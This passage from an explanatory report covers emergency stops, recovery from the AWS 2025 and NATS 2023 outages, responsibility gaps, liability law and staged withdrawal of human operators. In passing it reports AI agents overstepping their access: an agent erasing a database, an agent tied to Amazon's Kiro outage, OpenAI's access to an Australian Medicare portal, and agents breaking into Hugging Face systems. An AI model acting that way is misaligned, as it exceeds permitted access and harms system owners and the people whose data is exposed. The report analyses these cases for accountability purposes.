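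If the stop itself did $100,000 of damage, she would need to be at least 50% sure. A gentler stop requires less certainty, so she can use it earlier. A robotaxi company could first refuse new passengers, then let cars finish their trips, then have them pull over, and use an immediate halt last.

Restarting a system requires more caution than stopping it because the fault may still be there, so it makes sense to let many people stop the system but only a few restart it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs investment firms that trade by algorithm, applies this principle to software. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

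Faults that develop faster than people can respond need an automatic trigger, such as a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading when a price moves too far too quickly. Suppose an exchange pauses trading in a share for five minutes whenever its price moves more than 10% from its level five minutes earlier. If the share was at $50 five minutes ago, trading would pause if it fell below $45 or rose above $55. The pause occurs whether the cause is a software error or bad news about the company, and it extends the time to harm by giving people time to find out which. It also prevents honest investors from selling, which is a reason to keep it short.

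The regulation also requires trading firms' own systems to block orders at abnormal prices, orders that are too large, and excessive numbers of messages to an exchange. These checks run before an order leaves the firm, while a circuit breaker acts only after the price has moved.

### The EU's kill function

The same regulation requires each firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have direct access to the function or always be able to contact someone who does.

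*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that a kill function need not be a single button. A firm with several trading systems can combine switches and procedures, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Using many separate switches may be too slow. If a firm has eight and each takes 15 seconds to find and operate, one person needs two minutes to use them all.

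Cancelling unexecuted orders does not stop the algorithm from sending new ones, and the firm still owns whatever it has already bought. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the remaining orders and positions.

The firm's own kill function may fail along with the rest of its systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers this by requiring exchanges to have a kill function too, which they use at a firm's request if the firm is technically unable to delete its orders. Other industries could also add a second stop that a different organisation operates with different equipment.

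ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators that focuses on areas where their supervision of these rules had diverged, including controls on orders before they are sent and the testing of algorithms.

### Testing a stop

EU trading firms must test their continuity arrangements every year. They must also check that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. This is a sensible test for a busy market, but a runaway algorithm might send each order a hundred times, so the test is weak for that case.

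Under the rules, these stress tests must not affect live trading, but testing on a copy of the system can't establish whether the stop command reaches every live machine. A robotaxi company could check this by stopping five cars at a quiet hour, then fifty, and timing how long the last one takes to park. It should repeat the test with the usual network connection switched off, because that connection may have failed when the company needs to stop the cars.

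A test should also check whether unfinished work resumes correctly. If the benefits office halts a run of 3,000 payments after sending 1,200, the restarted run should send only the remaining 1,800. If it starts again from the top of the list, the safety mechanism will have caused 1,200 people to be paid twice.

### AWS, October 2025

Even after a well-tested stop, the system has to be restored, which can take much longer than fixing the original fault. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in automated address management, which ran on ordinary software rather than AI, disrupted AWS's services in northern Virginia for more than 14 hours.

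AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* gives the causes and times. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner writes lists of the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the newest list in the directory. That night they went wrong as follows:

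1. One Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays while installing it.
2. The Planner wrote many newer lists in the meantime, and a second Enactor installed one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted old lists, including the one now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry.
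5. With the active list missing, no Enactor could install another, so a person had to repair the directory by hand.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS. By 1:15 a.m. they had made temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the DNS addresses at 2:25 a.m.

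That was 2 hours and 37 minutes after the fault began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours longer. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes, which it couldn't do without DynamoDB. Virtual computers that were already running kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers that had missed their checks. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many servers to contact again that its attempts expired before it could complete them, and it queued them all again.

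This kind of queue may never clear. Suppose the manager can handle 100 servers a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If 10,000 servers need attention at once, it reaches only the first 500 in time. It then spends 95 minutes on expired attempts, while the new attempts that replaced them also expire in the queue. If it admits only 400 servers at a time, it finishes each batch in four minutes, within the five-minute limit, and all 10,000 servers in 100 minutes.

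AWS's engineers took a similar approach at 4:14 a.m., when they restricted incoming work and restarted selected machines. They had no established procedure for this situation and had already tried several remedies. By 5:28 the manager had reconnected to every server. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual computers started without working connections until 10:36.

Another automated system, which removed machines that failed health checks, made this worse. Some of the new machines failed only because their network settings hadn't arrived, so the system repeatedly removed them and put them back, then diverted traffic away from equipment that worked. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic diversion at 9:36. AWS later disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them.

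### UK air traffic control, August 2023

When the UK's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, NATS, the company responsible for it, held four hours of processed flight data, which set a deadline for restoring the system. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains that one flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, caused the failure. Two places along the route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, share the code DVL. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then stopped, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

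It was a public holiday, and the specialist engineer was on call at home. The table follows the response against the four-hour store.

| Time | Event | Stored data left |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops and manual entry begins | 4 h |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries a restart | 3 h 33 min |
| 09:06 | First contact with the specialist, who works remotely | 3 h 26 min |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in | 2 h 20 min |
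| 11:00 | Limits on flights take effect | 1 h 32 min |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives | 45 min |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a design expert | 39 min |
| 12:32 | The store runs out | None |
| 12:39 | First call with the software's supplier | None for 7 min |
| 12:58 | The supplier explains how to isolate the faulty plan | None for 26 min |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | None for 1 h 55 min |

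The journey to the site took 95 minutes, although the roster expected specialists to be within an hour of it. Specialists had to come in because nobody could do a full restart remotely. But the restart didn't work either. The faulty plan was still at the front of the queue, so the system received it each time it reconnected, and stopped again. NATS's engineers knew the two systems involved but not how they interacted. The supplier understood the interaction and found the answer within about half an hour.

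NATS followed its escalation procedure, which went from one level of expertise to the next. Processing resumed 108 minutes after NATS first called the supplier. If NATS had called the supplier at 09:06, when it called the specialist, then at the same pace the system would have been running again at 10:54, well before the store ran out. The supplier might have needed longer without NATS's earlier work, which had helped it rule out several causes.

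NATS also had less than four hours to act. Flights change speed and route, so the stored data goes out of date, and NATS says that after about two hours its staff can't enter the changes fast enough without limits on traffic. The practical deadline was therefore around 10:32. To meet it at the same pace, NATS would have had to call the supplier by 08:44, before anyone had tried a restart.

A better fallback state would have helped more than a faster phone call. The system could have set aside the one faulty plan and continued with the rest. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether only one plan was faulty, and the supplier argued that skipping messages could corrupt later updates. The review panel still thought the design should have isolated the faulty data. An addendum supports the panel's view, because tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the software would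 have sent this plan to a person and kept running. The supplier had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had never known that the check existed.

Nobody reported a safety incident directly caused by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

### Preparing for the next recovery

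Engineers need a way into the system that doesn't depend on it. AWS had to repair some of its own tools before it could fix much else, and NATS had trouble verifying the specialist's login details. AWS's customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. Its support site had moved to another region as planned, but an account system was sending it incorrect responses, and AWS had prepared only for the account system not responding. An organisation can keep emergency accounts and contact numbers on separate equipment, and have someone log in with those accounts every month while the normal route is switched off.

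For any repair that requires a visit, travel counts towards the response time. NATS contacted its specialist after 34 minutes. Had the specialist left at once, the 95-minute journey would have ended 129 minutes after the failure, past the two-hour limit. NATS estimated that keeping such specialists on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. At that cost, the staff would have to prevent one such failure every four to nine years to pay for themselves, and in this case being on site would not have been enough. The panel suggested on-site cover for the busier summer months. Better remote access, which NATS was also considering, may be cheaper. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) says that all 34 of the panel's recommendations are now complete or part of continuing work, but the recommendation on specialist cover only asked NATS to reconsider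 its arrangements.

Manual work can rarely replace automation at full scale. NATS staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled 800 in a busy hour. Reaching 80% of the system's capacity manually would have taken about 200 more people and £10.75 million a year, and NATS expected more mistakes. The panel accepted that this wasn't justified. NATS used its manual capacity mainly to update information on aircraft already in the air. Other organisations should also decide in advance which work comes first, because staff who must choose during a failure may simply start at the top of the queue.

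The last preparation is to rehearse the restart. The panel recommended regular joint rehearsals by air traffic control, airlines and airports, and AWS is building tests of the recovery process that failed. Such tests should begin with a full backlog, because AWS's server manager worked normally until it had to catch up with every server at once. A test with empty queues would not have revealed the problem.

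## Settling who answers for the outcome

The NATS failure could be blamed on several parties, including the software's supplier, NATS itself and the engineer on call. It is even harder to say who should answer for a failure on a platform with few or no operators. Arguments about this often make no progress because people use "responsible" to mean different things.

### Cause, blame, payment and explanation

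Suppose the imaginary benefits office sends a fraud finding to an honest claimant. Finding out who caused the harm means tracing the events that led to it. A programmer wrote a rule that treated a missing reply as fraud, a manager switched the software on, and the post office returned a letter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with older industrial disasters and points out that accidents arise from a combination of causes.

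Blame is narrower, because it requires that someone could have known better and acted differently. The programmer may have been told that letters always arrive, but the manager saw the returned envelopes pile up and so has a weaker excuse.

The office can owe the claimant compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong, much as an insurer pays for storm damage. Someone also has to explain the finding to her, and that person may be a new employee who had no part in it.

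Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) describes a European Commission report that distinguishes an accountability gap (nobody gives a public account of the harm), a culpability gap (nobody is to blame) and a compensation gap (nobody pays). Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) add a gap that opens before any harm occurs, when nobody takes active responsibility for preventing it.

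An organisation can close some of these gaps without closing the others. For example, it can set money aside for victims and appoint someone to answer their questions long before anyone knows whether someone is to blame.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The claim that AI can leave nobody to blame goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

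It is harder to hold an operator or programmer responsible when a machine learns while it works. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, stores how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after it reached Mars.

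His next example is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their best level, but it cannot predict what a lift will do on a particular morning. Because such a system learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

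Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check everything the machine does. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he points out that the software is meant for places that have no expert. Supervision also fails when the machine has better information than the person or works too fast for the person to follow. He thinks society will not give up such machines, and concludes that it faces a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

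His argument does not apply to every automated platform. MiDAS followed rules that people had written, so its makers could have worked out what it would do. The argument applies better to AI agents, whose developers cannot predict each action.

A person can be to blame for harm without foreseeing exactly how it will happen. We blame someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, even though he does not know which child it will bite. Danaher mentions philosophers who model responsibility for machines on responsibility for trained animals. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent access to a live database cannot predict which command will erase it, but can foresee that one might.

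Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, though he calls that "a different point". It is the main point for anyone planning to withdraw operators, because somebody did control the decision to run the system with those powers and safeguards.

He also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. It can be clear who pays even when nobody is to blame. He says that when a remotely driven Mars vehicle is lost in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

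### Two replies to Matthias

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not an appropriate target for blame, there is still no gap, because there was never anyone it would have been right to blame. Tigard also sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies, and suggests that people might hold some machines responsible in some ways.

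The dilemma is a good answer to people who insist on finding someone to blame. It is less useful to a claimant who has lost her savings, since she can reasonably expect repayment and an explanation whether or not anyone deserves blame. Holding the software responsible would not help her either, because it has no money to repay her.

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and every option involves some wrong. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two dying patients, aged 80 and 50. People may persuade themselves that such a choice was not really tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else, who then carries the guilt. A machine can make the choice without suffering. But handing it to a machine relieves people of the burden only if they accept the gap and don't trace the choice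 back to whoever handed it over.

Di Nucci objects that people cannot shed responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers let software divide the budget between treatments, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, as when two parties take a dispute to an arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice.

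Companies may also use the argument as an excuse. Danaher discusses what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which someone hides their part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which pointed to its algorithm's complexity after the algorithm helped advertisers target anti-Semites. As safeguards, Danaher proposes asking openly, before delegating, whether the choice really is tragic, and compensating people from social insurance funds if the decision goes badly.

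Even if Danaher is right, his argument covers few decisions on a typical platform. Paying a claimant twice, deleting a database and blocking an ambulance are plain mistakes. The argument fits better when a robotaxi company has two cars blocking different ambulances and can free only one. Danaher would also delegate only to a system that people have good reason to consider reliable, so his argument cannot be used to defend an untested one.

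### The safety driver in Tempe

In practice, people often find someone to blame even where a responsibility gap should leave nobody. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains how the blame can fall on an operator who had only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

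Her article opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, American television was showing video of Vasquez looking down into her lap. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

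Elish wrote before the outcome of the investigations was known. The table compares the NTSB's conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with what happened in the criminal courts.

| | NTSB's finding | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
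| Uber | Contributing causes: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and no adequate way of dealing with their complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture | In March 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal liability |

The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

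Vasquez was partly to blame. Her job was to watch the road, but FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash* reports that she was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had a much better chance of stopping in time.

But Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had made it harder. In late 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) notes that the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the failings of both the car and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

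Elish's term therefore partly fits the Tempe case. The driver had some control and misused it, but the company had far more control over her working conditions and faced no criminal charge. Convicting a person who was filmed looking at her lap is much easier than proving that a company's safety culture was criminal.

Each of the four questions had a different answer. Several people and organisations contributed to the death, and the criminal courts convicted one of them. Uber reportedly settled with the victim's family, so it probably bore much of the cost. The NTSB gave the fullest public explanation, 20 months after the crash.

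### Where the blame goes when there is no operator

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. Elish finds one at Three Mile Island and another in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, but not in the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six known patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely to form right after a well-publicised accident, when an operator is visible and the causes are still unknown.

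When the operator is removed, the blame can move to someone else. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident reports for its self-driving cars, which attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers. Elish noticed that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. She suggests the cars may have driven more slowly or cautiously than people expected, in which case the drivers behind them took the blame for a misunderstanding between driver and car.

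Inside a company, the blame can fall on whoever last touched the system. When Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error," it directed attention to one engineer's permissions and away from the people who decided what an agent could do with them. A manager can guard against this by waiting to name a culprit until investigators have established who set the conditions for the mistake, including the staffing, the permissions and the deadline.

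### Human oversight as an excuse

If a nearby human can take the blame, an organisation has a reason to keep one there even when that person can do little good. Ben Green made this criticism of government policy in a 2022 article. Many policies let officials use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it, which assumes people can do so effectively. Green found no empirical support for that assumption and argued that such policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the resulting harm.

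Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote Green and extend the charge to companies and commentators. The term, modelled on greenwashing, means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without disclosing what the human does. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks, and tended to do worse when the AI alone outperformed the people.

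This comparison is demanding because a team can do worse than its better partner would alone and still do better than an unaided person. But it undermines the claim that adding a person to a good system must make the system safer.

Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, information flows from sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the motors, so a person can be part of the circuit. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. That goes a little too far, since an appeal sends a decision back to the office that made it, though slowly. Their practical advice is better than this argument. When someone mentions a human in the loop, they suggest asking whether the person is training the system or taking part in its decisions, what effect the person has, and whether there is evidence of that effect.

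The law can reward humanwashing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded some systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues see this as an incentive to claim human involvement. They make the same complaint about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which attaches certain rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing", but here they overstate the problem. People can request their personal data however a decision was made. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a bank cannot avoid the rules simply by having an employee give final approval.

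### Why a named person is still worth having

Green criticizes relying on a person as a safeguard without checking that it works. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight is effective, and submit that evidence for public review, before they adopt an algorithm. His position is consistent with having someone in charge.

A named owner can do things that a reviewer in the middle of the process cannot. A claimant needs someone with the power to reverse a fraud finding against her, and an engineer at 2 a.m. needs to know whose permission counts. A director who knows she will have to explain a failure in public also has a reason to ask awkward questions before launch, though it would be hard to measure how many failures this incentive prevents.

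The organisation should name someone as responsible for the outcome who can see what the system does, can change or stop it, and controls enough staff and money to act on what she learns. A caseworker with 90 seconds per file can do none of this. The organisation should instead name the director who bought the software and set the caseload, because she meets all three conditions.

The director could become a more senior scapegoat, signing for a system she does not understand. To avoid this, the organisation can give her the right to refuse a launch and require her to record the evidence she relied on. It should also separate compensation from blame. If the organisation or its insurer pays, victims don't have to prove that the director was at fault, and she has less reason to hide what went wrong.

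### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to settle parts of this, though each law answers only some of the four questions.

| Law | What it settles | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Who oversees a high-risk system, and what it must log | 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Who pays when defective software injures someone or damages property | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
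| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Who answers for how an approved self-driving car drives | Became law on 20 May 2024; the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027 |
| California AB 1777 | Who receives the notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule | 1 July 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Whether a defendant can blame the AI's autonomy | 1 January 2026 |

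The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. Once they apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 14 will require a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

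These articles address part of Green's criticism, since an overseer without authority would not satisfy them. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch, so an office could formally comply even if its reviewers miss most of them. Article 86 is more useful to the claimant because it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a caseworker signs the decision.

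The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the company does not disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, so the company can lose the case over a missing log. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. In a case like Tempe, a manufacturer could not reduce what it owed the pedestrian's family by pointing to an inattentive safety driver.

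However, the directive has large gaps. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. It would not help a claimant wrongly made to pay a fraud penalty, or a company whose business database an agent had erased. They would have to rely on a contract, ordinary negligence law or their rights against public authorities.

Britain's Act deals with the crumple zone most directly. When an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and an authorised company answers for that instead. When nobody inside the car is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was liable. The immunity covers only approved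 cars, so a safety driver testing a prototype would probably be as exposed to prosecution as Vasquez was.

In California, police officers could not easily ticket a car with no driver. AB 1777, which also set the 30-second limit for emergency hotlines, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit. The notice is not a fine, so its effect depends on how the department responds.

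Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defences, including that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the fault. In California, they could therefore still raise a version of Matthias's argument by disputing what they should have foreseen.

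### Telling the people affected

People cannot ask for an explanation or compensation if they don't know that anything happened. OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, and notice was given in September. The notice therefore came at least 63 days after the event (from 30 June to 1 September) and at most 121 days after it (from 1 June to 30 September).

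Most legal deadlines would not have started in June. Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation that suspects a serious data breach 30 days to assess it, then requires it to notify the regulator and the people at risk as soon as practicable. The GDPR generally allows 72 hours to notify a regulator. Both periods start when the organisation suspects or learns of the breach, so an organisation with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices immediately. Whether either law applies depends on whether the intrusion exposed personal information.

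These laws also place the duty mainly on whoever holds the data. That makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't notify the victims. It works less well when the intruder is another company's AI agent, because that company may be the only party that can find out what happened. Hugging Face detected the agents that broke into its systems, but future victims may not detect such an intrusion.

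An organisation that runs agents should therefore set its own deadline for reporting intrusions. It could promise to tell the owner of any outside system within 24 hours of first suspecting that an agent has entered it, even if it cannot yet say what the agent saw. The first message needs only the time, the accounts or addresses involved and the name of someone to call. The organisation should also report how long the intrusion went unnoticed, because that shows whether its monitoring works.

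### What to write down

Answering each of the four questions depends on a record that somebody made at the time. The table shows one such record for the benefits office's faulty overnight payment run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of payments and her deputy, by name |
| Authority to stop | The duty manager only; the engineer on call has none |
| System version | Payment rules, version 41, installed at 4:30 p.m. the day before, with the name of whoever approved it |
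| Inputs | The night's claims file, the number of claims in it and a saved copy |
| Action | Payments doubled from 2:00; money left the bank at 2:45 |
| Alerts | Check of totals failed at 2:12; engineer woke at 2:20 |
| Human decisions | Engineer confirmed the fault at 2:45 and asked for a halt; manager agreed at 3:00; run stopped at 3:10 |
| Retention period | Ten years |

The people who decided how often to check the totals and who was allowed to halt a run had more control over the outcome than the engineer did. She took 50 minutes to stop the run after waking up, but the record shows that she spent 15 of them finding a manager, because the office had not let her act alone. Someone who heard only about the 50 minutes would probably blame her.

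For each human decision, the office should record the person's name, the time, what she saw on the screen, which options she had and how long she spent. Michigan's files had an employee's name beside many stages, but it was still unclear who had decided what. If an AI agent took part, the record of its actions should come from the platform's own logs, since the agent's account may be wrong.

People make some of the most important decisions long before the system runs. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to trace requirements and responsibilities.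 A record of who chose cost as the measure, why, and what else they considered would have given a later reviewer a starting point.

How long to keep the record depends on how late someone can bring a claim. The AI Act's minimum of six months would have been far too short in Michigan. Logs from October 2013 could have been deleted in April 2014, 16 months before the agency switched off its automatic findings. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim can generally sue for up to ten years after the product went on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

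Privacy is a better reason than storage to keep less, because the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The office can store names separately from the technical record, limit who may connect the two, and delete the names once the last deadline for a claim or an appeal has passed. Storage is seldom a good reason. At 4,000 claims a week, the office would make about 2.1 million decisions in ten years, and at 100 kilobytes each, their records would take up about 208 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

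## Withdrawing operators in stages and bringing them back

Records of who decided what, and how it turned out, also help an organisation judge how far it can withdraw its operators. Withdrawing them in stages makes sense because each stage can produce evidence for the next while people are still there to correct mistakes.

### Five stages and the evidence for each

A machine can advise, act with approval, act while someone watches, act with people on call, or act alone within limits. The table shows what the imaginary benefits office might require at each stage.

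| Stage | Evidence needed | Sign that calls for a step back |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises and caseworkers decide | To move on: on a random sample of claims, it makes no more errors than caseworkers who haven't seen its answer | Its errors cluster in one group, such as people with irregular wages |
| Software acts with approval | To move on: caseworkers catch most planted errors and find few real ones | Caseworkers approve faster and miss more planted errors |
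| Software acts while a caseworker watches | To move on: the watcher rarely steps in, and hardly ever to prevent real harm | The watcher prevents a serious harm that set off no alarm |
| Software acts with people on call | To move on: every rehearsed response beats the time to harm, even at night with a full queue | A real response comes too late |
| Software acts alone within limits | To stay: regular samples and outcome measures remain within the agreed range | Errors leave that range, or a kind of claim appears that nobody tested |

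Different tasks can be at different stages. The office might let software send reminder letters on its own for years while caseworkers still approve every fraud finding.

Counting only the harm that got through makes it easy to pass a stage too soon. Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims, each subject to a caseworker's approval. The caseworkers stop 48 wrong decisions and miss two, which reach claimants. Counting only those two gives an error rate of one in 5,000, but the software made 50 errors, or one in 200. Claimants would face that higher rate once the caseworkers had gone.

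Interventions also need checking, because a safety driver who brakes may have prevented a crash or interrupted a manoeuvre that would have ended safely. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the braking and count how often it ends in a crash.

The office should write down its thresholds before a stage begins, because managers who have already budgeted for the savings will be tempted to accept results that fall just short. The named owner should be able to order a return to an earlier stage on suspicion, without anyone else's approval, but moving forward again should require the full evidence.

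### The case for taking people out

Robotaxis are the strongest evidence that a machine can do a dangerous job better than the people it replaces. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

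The first percentage is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. That count is small, but the difference is too large to be explained by luck. Even if Waymo's long-run average for that distance were nearly nine crashes, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Waymo produces these figures itself, using a method its researchers have published in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles, taking the human crash rate from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. For that rate, Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

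It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction becomes about 74%.

*Rise of the machines*, an independent study led by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 2026, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller number. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. Teoh's team had to judge from the companies' written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

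The result varied by city. Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two measures cover different crashes and periods, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a single percentage. In Austin the rate was 4% higher over about 555,000 miles, which means very little because an average driver would have about two such crashes in that distance.

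Insurance claims offer a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's comparison still calls for caution because it covers all human drivers, including impaired ones, whereas a taxi company would be replacing professionals, who may crash less often. Waymo says nobody publishes enough data on taxi drivers to compare them separately.

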